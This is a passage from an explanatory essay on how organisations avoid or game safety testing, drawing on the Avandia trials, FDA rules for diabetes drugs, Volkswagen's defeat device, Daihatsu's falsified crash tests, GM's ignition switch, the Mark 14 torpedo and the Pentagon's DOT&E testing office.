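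None of this proves that companies rig their trials. A success rate of 55 out of 57 might show only that companies are good at predicting results. By the time a company pays for a large trial, it has years of data on its drug, and it would be foolish to fund a comparison it expected to lose. Oostrom's comparison of psychiatric drugs suggests that good prediction is not the full explanation, though she traced most of the gap between sponsors to unpublished trials rather than to trial design.

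Even if good prediction explains most of the pattern, doctors still lack the comparisons that companies expect to lose, which are often the ones doctors most need. A company that declines to fund such a comparison is avoiding a test in the ordinary sense. Rivals could fund it, but they have their own drugs to protect and will choose comparisons they expect to win.

### Avandia and the demand for outcomes trials

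Rosiglitazone, which GlaxoSmithKline sold as Avandia, reached the American market in the same month as Vioxx. The FDA approved it because it lowered blood sugar in people with type 2 diabetes. Heart disease is a leading cause of death in these patients, but nobody had shown what the drug did to their hearts.

In May 2007 Nissen and Wolski pooled 42 trials in *Effect of Rosiglitazone on the Risk of Myocardial Infarction and Death from Cardiovascular Causes*. They counted 86 heart attacks among patients on rosiglitazone and 72 in the comparison groups, which were smaller overall. The odds of a heart attack were 43% higher on the drug (confidence interval 3% to 98%). Many of the trials came from a public register that GlaxoSmithKline had set up after New York State sued it for concealing results about an antidepressant. The register gave outsiders much of the data for an analysis that the company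 had not published.

A few more heart attacks in the comparison groups would have made Nissen and Wolski's result statistically insignificant. GlaxoSmithKline pointed to RECORD, its own trial of 4,447 patients, which European regulators had asked for. RECORD was a non-inferiority trial with a margin of 20%, and its main outcome was any death or hospital admission from heart or circulatory disease. In 2009 it reported a ratio of 0.99, with an upper limit of 1.16, so the drug passed. But for heart attacks alone the ratio was 1.14 and the upper limit was 1.63, so the trial could not rule out the increase Nissen and Wolski had found. It also showed that the drug doubled the risk of heart failure, a danger doctors already knew about.

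In 2010 the FDA severely restricted rosiglitazone and European regulators suspended it. Three years later, after independent researchers had rechecked RECORD's data, the FDA lifted most of its restrictions. Whether the drug causes heart attacks is still uncertain, largely because nobody ran a big enough trial while it was widely used.

Vioxx and Avandia led Congress to change the law in 2007. Before then, the FDA could ask a company to study a drug already on sale, but usually could not require it. The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act allowed the FDA to require a study when it has evidence of a serious risk, or when the available data suggest there may be one. The FDA must first consider whether reports of side effects and patient records would be enough. A company that refuses can be fined up to $10 million in one proceeding, which is about a day and a half of sales for a drug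 as popular as Vioxx. The FDA can also impose a stronger penalty by treating the drug as misbranded, which makes it illegal to sell.

In December 2008 the FDA went further with diabetes drugs and asked for evidence about heart risks before any problem had appeared. Before approval, a company had to show that its drug was unlikely to raise the risk of major heart problems by more than 80%. In the longer run, the limit was 30%. The upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio therefore had to be below 1.8 at first and below 1.3 later.

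The second limit was much more demanding. Suppose a drug has no effect on the heart, and its maker wants a 90% chance of proving that the risk ratio is below a limit m. If the trial has two equal groups, the number of heart attacks, strokes and deaths it must record is about

42 / (ln m)².

A limit of 1.8 requires 122 events, and a limit of 1.3 requires 611. If 2% of patients have an event each year, the company would need about 6,100 patient-years of data for the first limit and 30,500 for the second. It could meet the second by following 10,000 people for about three years. It also had a reason to recruit the high-risk patients that the Vioxx trials had left out, because they would produce the events sooner.

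### What the diabetes trials found

Companies ran more than a dozen of these outcomes trials. Four of the larger ones show the range of results.

| Drug (year reported) | Patients | Risk ratio for major heart problems | Other important finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saxagliptin (2013) | 16,492 | 1.00 | 27% more hospital admissions for heart failure |
| Empagliflozin (2015) | 7,020 | 0.86 | 38% fewer deaths from heart and circulatory disease |
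| Liraglutide (2016) | 9,340 | 0.87 | 22% fewer deaths from heart and circulatory disease |
| Canagliflozin (2017) | 10,142 | 0.86 | About twice as many amputations, mostly of toes and feet |

The trials revealed harms the FDA had not been looking for. Its limits applied to heart attacks, strokes and deaths, and saxagliptin met them easily. The increase in heart failure appeared only because the trial was large and also recorded other outcomes. The increase in amputations with canagliflozin was also unexpected, although a later trial of the drug in people with kidney disease found no clear increase.

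Before its trial, empagliflozin was one of several new drugs that lowered blood sugar modestly. Afterwards, doctors began to prescribe it and related drugs to protect the heart and kidneys, eventually including in people without diabetes. Its makers gained a large market from a trial that regulators had pushed them to run. Managers who expect only bad news from a safety trial may underestimate its value.

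An outcomes trial of the size the policy required can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, which may have discouraged smaller companies from developing diabetes drugs. Most of the trials found neither harm nor benefit for the heart. In October 2018, the FDA's outside advisers voted 10 to 9 in favour of keeping the requirement in some form.

In March 2020 the FDA withdrew the 2008 rules and proposed a lighter standard, noting that none of the trials had found an increased risk of heart attack or stroke. Companies would need at least 4,000 patient-years of experience with the drug before approval, including at least 600 patients with heart or circulatory disease, but would no longer have to rule out a particular increase in risk. That would have been a great improvement on the early Vioxx trials. But at an event rate of 2% a year, 4,000 patient-years would produce about 80 events, too few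 to rule out even an 80% increase, and the trials might well miss a rise in heart failure like the one with saxagliptin.

### Registering trials and reporting their results

Since 2005 the leading medical journals have refused to publish a trial unless its investigators registered it, with its main outcome, before enrolling the first patient. A company that registers a trial can no longer hide that the trial exists, and outsiders can see if it changes the main outcome after looking at the data. The company can still choose a weak comparator or a short follow-up. The sharp fall in favourable results that Kaplan and Irvin found among publicly funded heart trials suggests that registration can matter a great deal, though companies may have responded differently.

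The 2007 Act added a duty to post the results of most trials of approved drugs on a government website, ClinicalTrials.gov, within a year of the trial finishing. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, checked 4,209 trials whose results were due by September 2019. Only 41% had results posted on time, and 64% had results posted at all. The government could have fined the sponsors of the others more than $10,000 a day but had not fined anyone.

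Companies complied more often than universities and hospitals. Since companies usually have more to lose from a bad result, fear of the findings is unlikely to be the main reason for the missing reports. Many universities, unlike companies, have no staff whose job is to meet regulatory deadlines.

Companies have also been inconsistent about doing the studies required of them. Woloshin and colleagues (2017), in *The Fate of FDA Postapproval Studies*, followed 614 studies that companies had agreed or been ordered to do in 2009 and 2010. Five to six years later, the companies had completed just over half and had not started about a fifth. Some delays have innocent causes, since patients have little reason to join a trial of a drug that their doctor can already prescribe. This is a reason to require the trial before approval, when the company cannot sell the drug until it has the results.

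## What do the car-testing scandals show?

Carmakers have to meet safety and emissions standards before they sell a car, so they cannot delay those tests as drug companies delay trials of approved drugs. But while drug companies largely design their own trials, carmakers follow a published procedure, so they know the speed, angle and temperature of a test years ahead. Several of the industry's scandals arose from how carmakers used that knowledge.

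### Who certifies a car

Europe and Japan use type approval, in which an authority certifies each new design. American safety rules rely on self-certification, in which the maker declares that its car meets federal standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) later buys and tests some cars. American emissions rules are closer to type approval, because the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must certify a model before it goes on sale. However, the EPA relies largely on the maker's own tests.

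Under type approval, the maker must satisfy an examiner once, often with a car it has prepared for the purpose. Under self-certification, the regulator can pick any car from a showroom, but the maker decides how thoroughly to test beforehand. General Motors (GM) training slides from 2008, attached to NHTSA's *Consent Order* (2014), give an example. A federal standard limits the injury when a head strikes the inside of a car, which can happen at many angles. GM's engineers had been treating one normal condition as the worst case. GM then had to add padding to about 189,000 cars that might not meet the standard, at an estimated cost of $10.9 million, and began checking the whole range of angles in ten-degree steps.

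Fixing a test in advance is useful because every maker faces the same test, a laboratory can repeat it, and a court can enforce the result. But engineers working within limits on money and weight will favour changes that improve the test result, and this need not involve dishonesty. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, compared the official fuel consumption of European cars with what drivers used. The gap grew from under 10% in 2001 to around 40% by 2015, as makers learned how to get better results from the laboratory procedure.

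### A crash the makers had not designed for

In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, added a crash test to its ratings. In its existing frontal test, 40% of the car's front struck a barrier at 40 miles per hour, and nearly every new model did well. In the new "small overlap" test, only 25% of the front struck a rigid barrier, on the driver's side, as happens when a car clips a tree. Such a crash largely misses the beams that absorb the energy of a wider impact. IIHS had found that small-overlap crashes made up about a quarter of the frontal crashes that killed or seriously injured people in the front seats.

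IIHS first tested 11 midsize luxury and near-luxury cars, and rated two good, one acceptable, four marginal and four poor. The makers knew that IIHS was developing the test, but they had designed these cars before the test counted towards their ratings. Volvo, which made one of the two good cars, had been running a similar test since the late 1980s. Its rivals could therefore have done the same, but the ratings don't show whether they feared the result or had never thought to run such a test.

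Carmakers responded quickly once the results were public. By 2016, 13 makers had changed the structure of 97 models, and nearly three-quarters of those models then earned a good rating. IIHS next took seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings and crashed them on the passenger side, where only one did well enough for a good rating. The Toyota RAV4 would have been rated poor, and its door came open. The RAV4 and the Nissan Rogue, which also did badly, had visibly different structures on their two sides.

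This comparison is unusually clean because the car and the type of crash were the same and only the side differed. The makers had a defence, since every moving car has a driver, many have no front passenger, and reinforcement adds weight and cost. But a passenger gained little from a good rating that covered only the driver's seat. IIHS started publishing passenger-side ratings in 2017, and 10 of the first 13 midsize cars it rated earned a good rating. In 2022 it added a back-seat dummy to its older frontal test, and only two of 15 small SUVs earned a good rating.

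Designing cars for the test still saved lives when the test resembled real crashes. IIHS later found that drivers of cars with a good small-overlap rating were about 12% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars rated poor.

### How Volkswagen's cars recognised the laboratory

The American emissions test is done indoors, with the car's driven wheels turning on rollers. A driver follows a published pattern of speeds for about half an hour and hardly moves the steering wheel. According to EPA's notice of violation to Volkswagen in September 2015, the company's software recognised the test from the steering position, speed, how long the engine had been running, and air pressure. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reports that Volkswagen admitted its diesel cars had a second calibration meant to run only during certification tests.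 On the road, the software turned the emission controls down. The cars then emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides (NOx), gases that damage the lungs, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

According to slides from West Virginia University's emissions centre, CAFEE (2019), the tests that exposed this were meant to show European lawmakers that low NOx emissions were feasible. The ICCT wanted to test diesel cars sold in the United States, and the university's team won the contract, which Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016) put at about $69,387.

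For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) fitted portable measuring equipment to three diesel cars and drove them over five Californian routes, on highways, in cities and up and down a mountain. They also drove one car nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State. Two of the cars went through the official test at the California regulator's laboratory as well. The report did not name the makers, but WVU Today (2015) later identified those two as Volkswagens. The third was a BMW.

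| Car | NOx in the official laboratory test | NOx on the five road routes |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen with a NOx trap | About half the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| Volkswagen with urea injection | Just over a third of the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| BMW with urea injection | Not part of the laboratory tests | Within the limit, except about 10 times the limit on the mountain route |

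Thompson and colleagues could rule out several innocent explanations. The cars had low mileage and showed no fault codes. Their engines were already warm on the road, so they should have run cleaner than in the laboratory test, which begins with a cold engine. The BMW's results showed that a diesel car could stay within the limit in most kinds of driving.

The measurements could not show why the Volkswagens failed. Thompson and colleagues suggested that one Volkswagen's excess emissions were partly due to its NOx trap, which seemed to fill up while the car was burning soot out of its filter. They warned against drawing conclusions about cars other than the three they tested.

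Volkswagen denied the real cause for almost 16 months after the report. It blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions, and in December 2014 it recalled cars for a software update. California's regulator then tested updated cars and found little improvement. The regulator and the EPA made clear that they would not approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesels without an explanation, and on 3 September 2015 the company's engineers admitted what the software did. The scandal has since cost Volkswagen more than $30 billion.

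### Why nobody had published a road test

Volkswagen's offence was falsification, so the question is whether everyone else avoided tests that might have revealed it. The cars had been on American roads for more than four years before a university team, working under a contract worth less than $70,000, found the problem.

The law gave American regulators little reason to test cars on the road. The NOx limit applied to the laboratory test, so a high reading on the road did not by itself prove a violation. EPA used its portable equipment mainly on heavy trucks. It had caught truck-engine makers using similar software in the 1990s, and trucks produced far more pollution than the few diesel cars on American roads, so this was a defensible use of a small budget.

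In Europe, where about half of new cars were diesels, the European Commission's own scientists reported in 2011 that diesel cars emitted much more NOx on the road than in the laboratory. ICCT (2014) then assembled road measurements of 15 diesel cars over 97 trips and found that they emitted, on average, about seven times the latest European NOx limit. All but one of the organisations that supplied the European data belonged to the Commission's working group on a new on-road test. Specialists therefore knew the excess well by then, but they had no rule that made it illegal.

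Rival carmakers had the equipment to test a Volkswagen and the money to buy one, but a maker that published such a result would have invited the same test of its own cars. After the scandal, Germany's approval authority tested 53 diesel models, and several makers, including Mercedes-Benz and Opel, agreed to recall about 630,000 cars in total because their emission controls ran at reduced strength in some conditions, such as cold weather. This shared weakness may have discouraged carmakers from testing one another's cars, but that is an inference from their interests, and some may never have thought of testing a rival's car on the road.

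EPA changed its testing within days of accusing Volkswagen. Vehicle Service Pros' *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen* (2015) reports that the agency told carmakers it was adding evaluations to find software that recognises a test, and that it might use any driving pattern a car could reasonably meet in normal use. Because carmakers would not know the pattern in advance, they could not program a car to recognise it.

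### Europe's on-road test

Europe began work on an on-road test before the scandal, and made it binding for new types of car in September 2017 and for all new cars two years later. The car carries portable equipment on public roads for 90 to 120 minutes, in town, in the country and on a motorway. Traffic and weather vary, so software cannot match the trip against a stored pattern.

The first version of the road test was lenient. A diesel car could emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit of 80 milligrams of NOx per kilometre and still pass. Lawmakers justified this allowance partly by the imprecision of portable equipment and partly by the time carmakers needed to adapt. For new types of car approved since September 2023, the multiple is 1.1.

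Roadside sensors in European cities have since measured less than half as much NOx from diesel cars approved under the on-road test as from the generation just before them. Lawsuits, city driving bans and a collapse in diesel sales that removed some of the weakest models also contributed. But makers had the necessary technology before 2017, as the BMW in the American tests suggests, and began to use it fully only when a test measured emissions on the road. The new test covers only a limited range of conditions, including temperature and altitude, and a car can still pollute more outside that range.

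### Daihatsu and the test nobody had time to fail

Volkswagen's engineers cheated because they could not meet the standard at a cost the company would accept. At Daihatsu, Toyota's small-car subsidiary, staff falsified tests that most of the cars could probably have passed.

In April 2023, after a whistle-blower came forward, Daihatsu admitted to manipulating side-collision tests for 88,000 cars. An outside committee it appointed found irregularities in another 174 items across 25 types of test, affecting 64 models and three engines, according to Toyota's *Notice of Additional Procedural Irregularities by Daihatsu in Certification Applications* (2023). The oldest irregularities dated from 1989, and they became more common from 2014 (Fortune, 2023). In some crash tests, staff had set off the airbags with a timer instead of letting the car's sensors detect the impact.

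The committee put much of the blame on development schedules. Daihatsu had won business by bringing out cheap cars quickly, and it planned on passing every certification test the first time. A failure would have meant building another car, booking another test and moving a launch date that managers treated as fixed. The committee's chair, Makoto Kaiami, said staff were under so much pressure to produce good results that they could not report problems to their superiors, according to CarSifu's *Toyota vows reform after affiliate Daihatsu caught in safety scandal*. He also criticised senior managers for having so little to do with the people doing the work.

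No senior manager needed to order anyone to cheat. If the car fails and the schedule has no room for a second attempt, the person running the test must either file a false report or miss the launch date. The van manager with a bonus at stake faced a similar choice. Such a schedule also makes a pass uninformative, because the record would show a pass however the car performed.

Daihatsu halted shipments of all its models in December 2023. Japan's transport ministry then rechecked them and cleared nearly all for sale, but withdrew its approval of three small trucks. Toyota said it knew of no accidents linked to the irregularities.

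Inquiries found similar conduct elsewhere in the Toyota group. Hino, the group's truck maker, admitted in 2022 that it had falsified emissions and fuel-economy data, in some cases as far back as 2003. In January 2024 an inquiry at Toyota Industries found that staff had measured the power of some diesel engines using different control software from the software in the engines the company sold. This made the readings vary less.

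In June 2024 Toyota admitted to irregularities in its own tests of seven models. Some resembled Daihatsu's, including the use of a timer to set off airbags. Toyota said others involved harsher tests than the rules required, such as a rear-impact test with an 1,800-kilogram trolley instead of the prescribed 1,100-kilogram one. The number of irregularities is therefore a poor measure of danger, since it can include cars that passed a harsher test as well as cars whose weaknesses were hidden.

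### General Motors' ignition switch

No certification test covered the fault that did the most damage at GM. In the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other small cars, the ignition key turned too easily, so a heavy key ring or a driver's knee could move it out of the "run" position. The engine then stopped, the driver lost power steering and power brakes, and the airbags could fail to inflate in a crash. GM's admissions to prosecutors, in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Verified Complaint* (2015), set out most of the history.

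| Date | What people found | What GM did |
|---|---|---|
| 2001–2002 | The supplier's tests showed that an early version of the switch turned too easily | The engineer in charge approved the switch anyway |
| November 2004 | Drivers were switching off the engine by accident | It opened the first of six engineering inquiries, and closed it four months later without action |
| April 2006 | Complaints about the switch kept reaching the engineer in charge | He put a stiffer switch in new cars but kept the old part number |
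| 2007 | A police officer and a university team each linked an airbag failure in a fatal crash to the key's position | Its safety investigators briefly took up airbag failures in the Cobalt, but did not follow up |
| March–May 2012 | GM engineers measured switches in scrapyards and found most of the older ones too weak | It spent months discussing remedies |
| April 2013 | An expert for a dead driver's family had compared an old switch with a newer one | It recalled the first cars 10 months later |

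GM began the recall in February 2014, more than nine years after the first inquiry, and it grew to about 2.2 million cars in the United States. GM acknowledged 15 deaths in its agreement with prosecutors. IndustryWeek's *GM Reaches Settlement After Criminal Ignition Probe* (2015) gives a total of 124 deaths and 275 serious injuries.

GM's board hired Anton Valukas, a lawyer whose firm already worked for the company, to find out why the recall took so long. Valukas (2014) told senators in *Testimony of Anton R. Valukas* that the engineers knew about the stalling but did not consider it a safety issue. The engineers who investigated in 2004 and 2005 did not understand that turning the key also disabled the airbags. They saw the switch as a "customer convenience" issue, according to his report (quoted in GM Authority, 2014).

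Because GM had classified the problem as an inconvenience rather than a safety defect, it didn't have to fix it and could weigh the cost of a fix against other uses of the money. Engineers rejected a stiffer switch and a new key design because neither offered "an acceptable business case", although the new key would have cost less than a dollar a car.

The law also gave GM a reason to avoid concluding that its cars had a safety defect. A carmaker must report a safety defect to NHTSA within five working days of determining that it has one, so the five days do not begin while the company is still undecided. Breaking this rule was not in itself a crime, and the largest possible civil penalty was $35 million, about two hours of GM's revenue in 2013.

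The Center for Auto Safety (2014), a consumer group, disputed that GM had simply misunderstood, arguing that Valukas had left out evidence that the company's top managers treated stalling as a safety defect. GM's admissions give this some support. GM admitted that its staff tried in 2005 to persuade NHTSA that stalling was not necessarily a safety defect. It also admitted that some employees understood by 2001 that the airbags would not work with the key in the wrong position. But those employees were not necessarily the ones who judged the switch, and in a company that large, some people can know a fact for years without the right person learning it.

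### Avoidance or ordinary failure?

Little of this delay was clearly test avoidance. In 2002 GM disregarded a test result it had. In 2005 it concealed what it knew when a manager kept the word "stall" out of a bulletin to dealers so that NHTSA would not notice. From the spring of 2012, some staff knew the switch was disabling airbags and concealed the matter by keeping it out of the normal recall process for about 20 months.

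The slow years in between look more like avoidance. In March 2012 the engineers made the decisive measurement very cheaply, with fish-weighing scales from a local bait shop. An earlier attempt to reproduce drivers' complaints had consisted of driving around a company parking lot, according to Insurance Journal (2014). GM had specific warnings and an inexpensive test, which together are usually good evidence of avoidance.

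The evidence of motive is missing here. The unchanged part number led investigators to believe that the switch was the same in old and new cars, so they had no obvious reason to compare the two. When one of them asked about changes, the engineer responsible denied making any that mattered. Valukas told a congressional hearing that he had found nobody who deliberately withheld something they considered safety information (House Energy and Commerce Committee, *The GM Ignition Switch Recall*, 2016). GM's later admissions contradict this for the period after spring 2012, but not for the years before. NHTSA also missed the defect (House Energy and Commerce Committee, *Committee Report Details NHTSA Failures in GM Ignition Switch Recall*, 2014), although it had no sales to protect. For most of the decade, poor communication and a lack of urgency explain GM's conduct better than fear of what a test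 might show.

GM did fear what its staff might write. In the 2008 slides, it told engineers to replace "problem" with "issue, condition, matter", "safety" with "has potential safety implications", and "defect" with "does not perform to design". The words to avoid included "dangerous", "serious" and "widow-maker". On one slide, GM criticised comments from employees who drove company cars, claiming that 34% of the comments contained inappropriate language, such as "This is a safety and security issue". It contrasted them with a precise description of failing windscreen wipers.

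Some of this was sound advice, because a description of what the wipers did is more useful to an investigator than a driver's alarm. The advice also came too late to explain the decisions of 2004 and 2005. But an engineer who isn't allowed to call a fault dangerous will find it harder to persuade anyone to pay for a test. In 2014 NHTSA made GM disavow the guidance in its training.

The same slides reproduced an account of a 1999 DaimlerChrysler memo that is better evidence of test avoidance than anything in GM's own case. NHTSA had wanted a survey to find out why some vehicles rolled backwards after drivers thought they had put them in park, and a DaimlerChrysler safety manager used the memo to list the arguments for and against it. One "significant risk" was that the survey might lend "product liability credence to a hypothesis we have long ignored". A lawyer later showed the memo to a jury,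 as had happened with Ford's documents in the Pinto case, and GM used it to teach its engineers to be careful about what they wrote.

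## Why would a military avoid testing its own weapons?

Fear of lawsuits, a factor in the car cases, hardly exists in the armed forces, because American service members generally cannot sue their government for injuries on duty. They can try to sue the company that made the weapon, but in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) the Supreme Court protected contractors that follow the government's specifications and warn it of any dangers known to them but not to the government. Contractors don't have to warn of dangers they are unaware of because they never tested for them.

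A weapons programme needs money from Congress every year, and a bad test result helps its rivals compete for that money. Its managers have much the same reasons as the van manager to avoid a delay. They usually move on after a few years, and in peacetime a fault that no test has found can stay hidden for decades. A weapon also deters an enemy only if the enemy thinks it works, and a published failure may reveal a weakness the enemy can exploit.

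Deterrence and security are reasons to keep a weapon's test results secret rather than to avoid testing it. Armed forces can classify the results, which should make them less reluctant to test. But a service can't easily hide a failure from the defence secretary or Congress, who decide its budget.

### The Mark 14 torpedo

The Mark 14 was the standard torpedo of American submarines when the United States entered the Second World War in December 1941. The navy's Bureau of Ordnance had designed, built and tested it. The torpedo had a secret magnetic exploder, meant to go off beneath a ship's keel, and a contact exploder triggered by impact.

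Each Mark 14 torpedo cost about $10,000, so the US Navy normally fired it with a harmless practice head and recovered it afterwards. In 1926 the navy tested an early magnetic exploder with a live charge against an old submarine, but it did not repeat the test with the finished Mark 14 before the war.

Crews soon reported that their torpedoes were passing under their targets. A miss didn't prove that the torpedo was faulty, because a captain who aimed badly also had a reason to blame it. The bureau tested the torpedo in February and March 1942. According to Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, it concluded that the torpedo ran four feet too deep, apparently because the practice heads used to calibrate it were lighter than real warheads. But the recorder that measured depth in such tests was prone to the same error as the torpedo's own depth gauge, so the bureau missed most of the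 fault.

Charles Lockwood, who commanded submarines in the south-west Pacific, tested torpedoes by firing them at a net. In June 1942, off Albany in Australia, the submarine *Skipjack* fired a torpedo set to run at 10 feet, and it cut the net at 25 feet. The Council of American Ambassadors' *The Great Torpedo Scandal* says the bureau rejected this result because of how the test torpedo was balanced. Lockwood modified the practice head to meet the objection, fired again and found the same fault.

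The tests proved that the torpedoes ran about 10 feet too deep, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Torpedo Versus Torpedo*. By then, Pacific Fleet submarines had fired more than 800 of them in combat, about a year's production, with little success. At $10,000 each, those torpedoes cost about $8 million, far more than testing them with a net and a few practice shots. The navy had also removed several captains for poor results, some unfairly.

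After the navy corrected the depth, two other faults remained. The magnetic exploder often went off too early or not at all, and many captains secretly disconnected it once out of sight of land, according to the reference site NavWeaps. The navy did not order it disabled until June 1943. The contact exploder then failed too. Lockwood, then in charge at Pearl Harbor, had live torpedoes fired at a Hawaiian cliff and warheads dropped onto steel plates. A square hit tended to jam the firing pin, while a glancing one usually set off the charge, so the best-aimed shots were the most likely to fail. The navy fixed this in September 1943, 21 months into the war.

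Tight budgets and confidence in the design explain the lack of pre-war tests at least as well as fear of the result. The German navy had similar trouble with its torpedoes in 1940, so the faults were not a sign of unusual incompetence. The bureau's conduct in 1942 is harder to defend, because by then it had specific warnings and a cheap test available. It left the testing to the submarine crews, then disputed what they found. The bureau had designed, built and approved the torpedo, so it could not blame anyone else for a failure.

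### Shooting at a loaded Bradley

The Bradley is an armoured vehicle that carries infantry into battle. The US Army began fielding it in the early 1980s. Its aluminium armour enclosed soldiers, fuel, cannon shells and anti-tank missiles, and critics feared that one hit could set off the fuel and ammunition. James Burton, an air force colonel who worked on testing for the defence secretary's office, wanted a live-fire test in which gunners would shoot Soviet-type weapons at a Bradley loaded for combat.

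The army preferred to begin by firing at components and at vehicles without live ammunition, and to use computer models to estimate what would happen in battle. It had a technical reason for this, because a loaded vehicle that blows up provides one result and leaves little to examine, while a shot at an unloaded one shows where the fragments went. The Bradley was also not designed to withstand every anti-tank weapon. *We're Being Shortchanged on New Army Vehicle*, an opinion piece in the Los Angeles Times, reported the army's argument that teams of Bradleys and modern tanks would be superior to their opponents, but objected that no reliable field measurements supported it.

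Congress asked its audit agency, the GAO, to examine the first round of tests. GAO's *Bradley Vehicle* (1986) concluded that they did not realistically show how vulnerable the vehicle was or how many casualties were likely. The army had gathered too little information, left expected casualties out of its report, and set test conditions that favoured the Bradley. The opinion piece adds that, according to the GAO, the army avoided shots that could have hit the stored ammunition directly.

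A second round of tests began in March 1986, but the army suspended it during a disagreement with the Department of Defense, as a second GAO report titled *Bradley Vehicle* (1986) describes. Congress then ordered more tests. GAO's *Bradley Vehicle Test Plans* (1987) criticised the new plan for including too few shots from some likely weapons to give statistically significant results.

That criticism partly supports the army's interest in models. If five shots in a row start no fire, the true chance of a fire could still be as high as 45%, at the usual 95% confidence level. No army will destroy enough vehicles to make that figure small. But a model includes only the effects its designers thought of, and they need some realistic shots to find what they missed.

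By 1990 the army's improvements included more armour, liners to protect the turret crew from flying debris, a better fire extinguisher, and new storage arrangements for fuel and ammunition, according to GAO's *Bradley Vehicle* (1990). The army might have made some of these changes anyway, but several address the dangers that led Burton to ask for a loaded vehicle.

In 1986 Congress also made such tests a general requirement. Under the live-fire law, now in Title 10 of the U.S. Code, a major system designed to protect its users cannot go beyond low-rate production until testers have fired likely enemy munitions at it. The system must carry the fuel, explosives and other dangerous materials it would normally carry in combat, so testers cannot rely on an empty vehicle. Testing must also happen early enough for designers to correct any flaws it reveals.

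The defence secretary can waive the full test by certifying to Congress that it would be unreasonably expensive and impractical, but must explain what will replace it. The money for the tests comes from the weapon's own budget, so a programme manager who is short of funds still has a reason to want fewer tests.

### An exercise that started again

The live-fire law applies to equipment, and no similar rule protects exercises that test battle plans. In the summer of 2002, the US Joint Forces Command ran Millennium Challenge, a $250 million exercise that combined computer simulations with thousands of real troops. Its commander said beforehand that the red team, which played the enemy, would be free to win.

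The red team's leader, a retired Marine general named Paul Van Riper, sent orders by motorcycle messenger so that American forces could not intercept them. He struck first with a mass of missiles and small boats. In the simulation, the American side lost more than a dozen ships, including an aircraft carrier.

The organisers restored the fleet and carried on. They later ordered the red team to leave air defences exposed and not to attack some of the arriving troops. Van Riper gave up his command in protest.

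The organisers argued in their defence that the exercise had other purposes. Congress had asked for it so that the armed forces could try new ways of fighting, and real units had travelled to practise landings at fixed times. General Peter Pace, then the second most senior American officer, argued that ending on the first day would have wasted almost two weeks of experiments. This is a good reason for refloating the ships, since the organisers could learn from the defeat and still use the remaining time.

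The eventual American victory in the exercise is poor evidence that the plan worked, because the command later acknowledged in its own report that the limits on the red team had effectively scripted the ending. The organisers began with a real adversarial test and weakened it after their side lost. They could have let the red team play freely in the simulation and rehearsed the landings separately.

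### The Pentagon's independent testers

Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983. Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2026) traces the decision to scandals such as the M16 rifle's malfunctions in Vietnam. The services still run most tests, while DOT&E oversees them and reports on the results.

The U.S. Code's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* requires the president to appoint the director with the Senate's consent and to tell Congress the reasons for any dismissal. The director can go to the defence secretary without anyone else's approval and also reports to Congress.

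A major programme cannot begin operational testing, meaning field tests under realistic combat conditions, until the director of DOT&E approves the plan. It cannot go beyond low-rate production until it has completed the tests and the director has reported on them. Employees of a contractor that worked on the system may not run the tests, and computer modelling alone does not count as operational testing, according to *Title 10, §4171* by the legislation tracker PolicyRisk.

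But DOT&E cannot stop the Pentagon from buying a weapon that performs badly. Manufacturers had delivered nearly 1,000 F-35 fighters under "low-rate" production before the Pentagon approved full production in March 2024. The office's influence therefore depends on what it publishes. It judged, for example, that the navy's Littoral Combat Ship probably could not continue its mission after a significant hit. In an earlier report, it found that the F-35 was far behind its test schedule, according to the Center for Public Integrity.

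### The cuts of 2025

On 27 May 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered DOT&E to cut its civilian staff to 30 and end its contractor support. In his memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), he said the purpose was to remove redundant work that no law required, and that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year. The office has since regained some posts, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026).

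| Authorised civilian posts | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Front office and unassigned | 17 | 8 | 8 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The number of programmes that DOT&E oversees fell from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025, partly because of staffing. The army's new rifle, the XM7, lost independent oversight of its operational testing, according to Defense-Aerospace's *Pentagon Restructures Testing Office and Oversight List, Prompting Questions Over XM7 Testing*.

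The GAO found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity. Staff told the GAO that they had taken on more programmes, some in unfamiliar fields, and that weapons with undocumented shortfalls were now more likely to reach troops. The staff also lost access to test data for about two months when a support contract stopped.

Some officials suspected that Hegseth cut the Pentagon's testing oversight office, DOT&E, to protect Golden Dome, President Trump's planned missile defence system. Bertrand reports in *Hegseth gutted Pentagon office that said it would oversee testing* that DOT&E put the project on its oversight list about a month before the cuts. One defence official told her, "This administration only wants wins." The Pentagon said the decision had "nothing to do with Golden Dome".

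The timing and the anonymous official's opinion are weak evidence of motive. The administration was cutting staff across the government that spring, and Hegseth's order affected every kind of weapon. By January 2026 the space and strategic group, which is the most likely to handle missile defence, had recovered more of its posts than the land group. But Warren's office says that, as of May 2026, the Pentagon had still not given Congress any analysis to justify the cuts.

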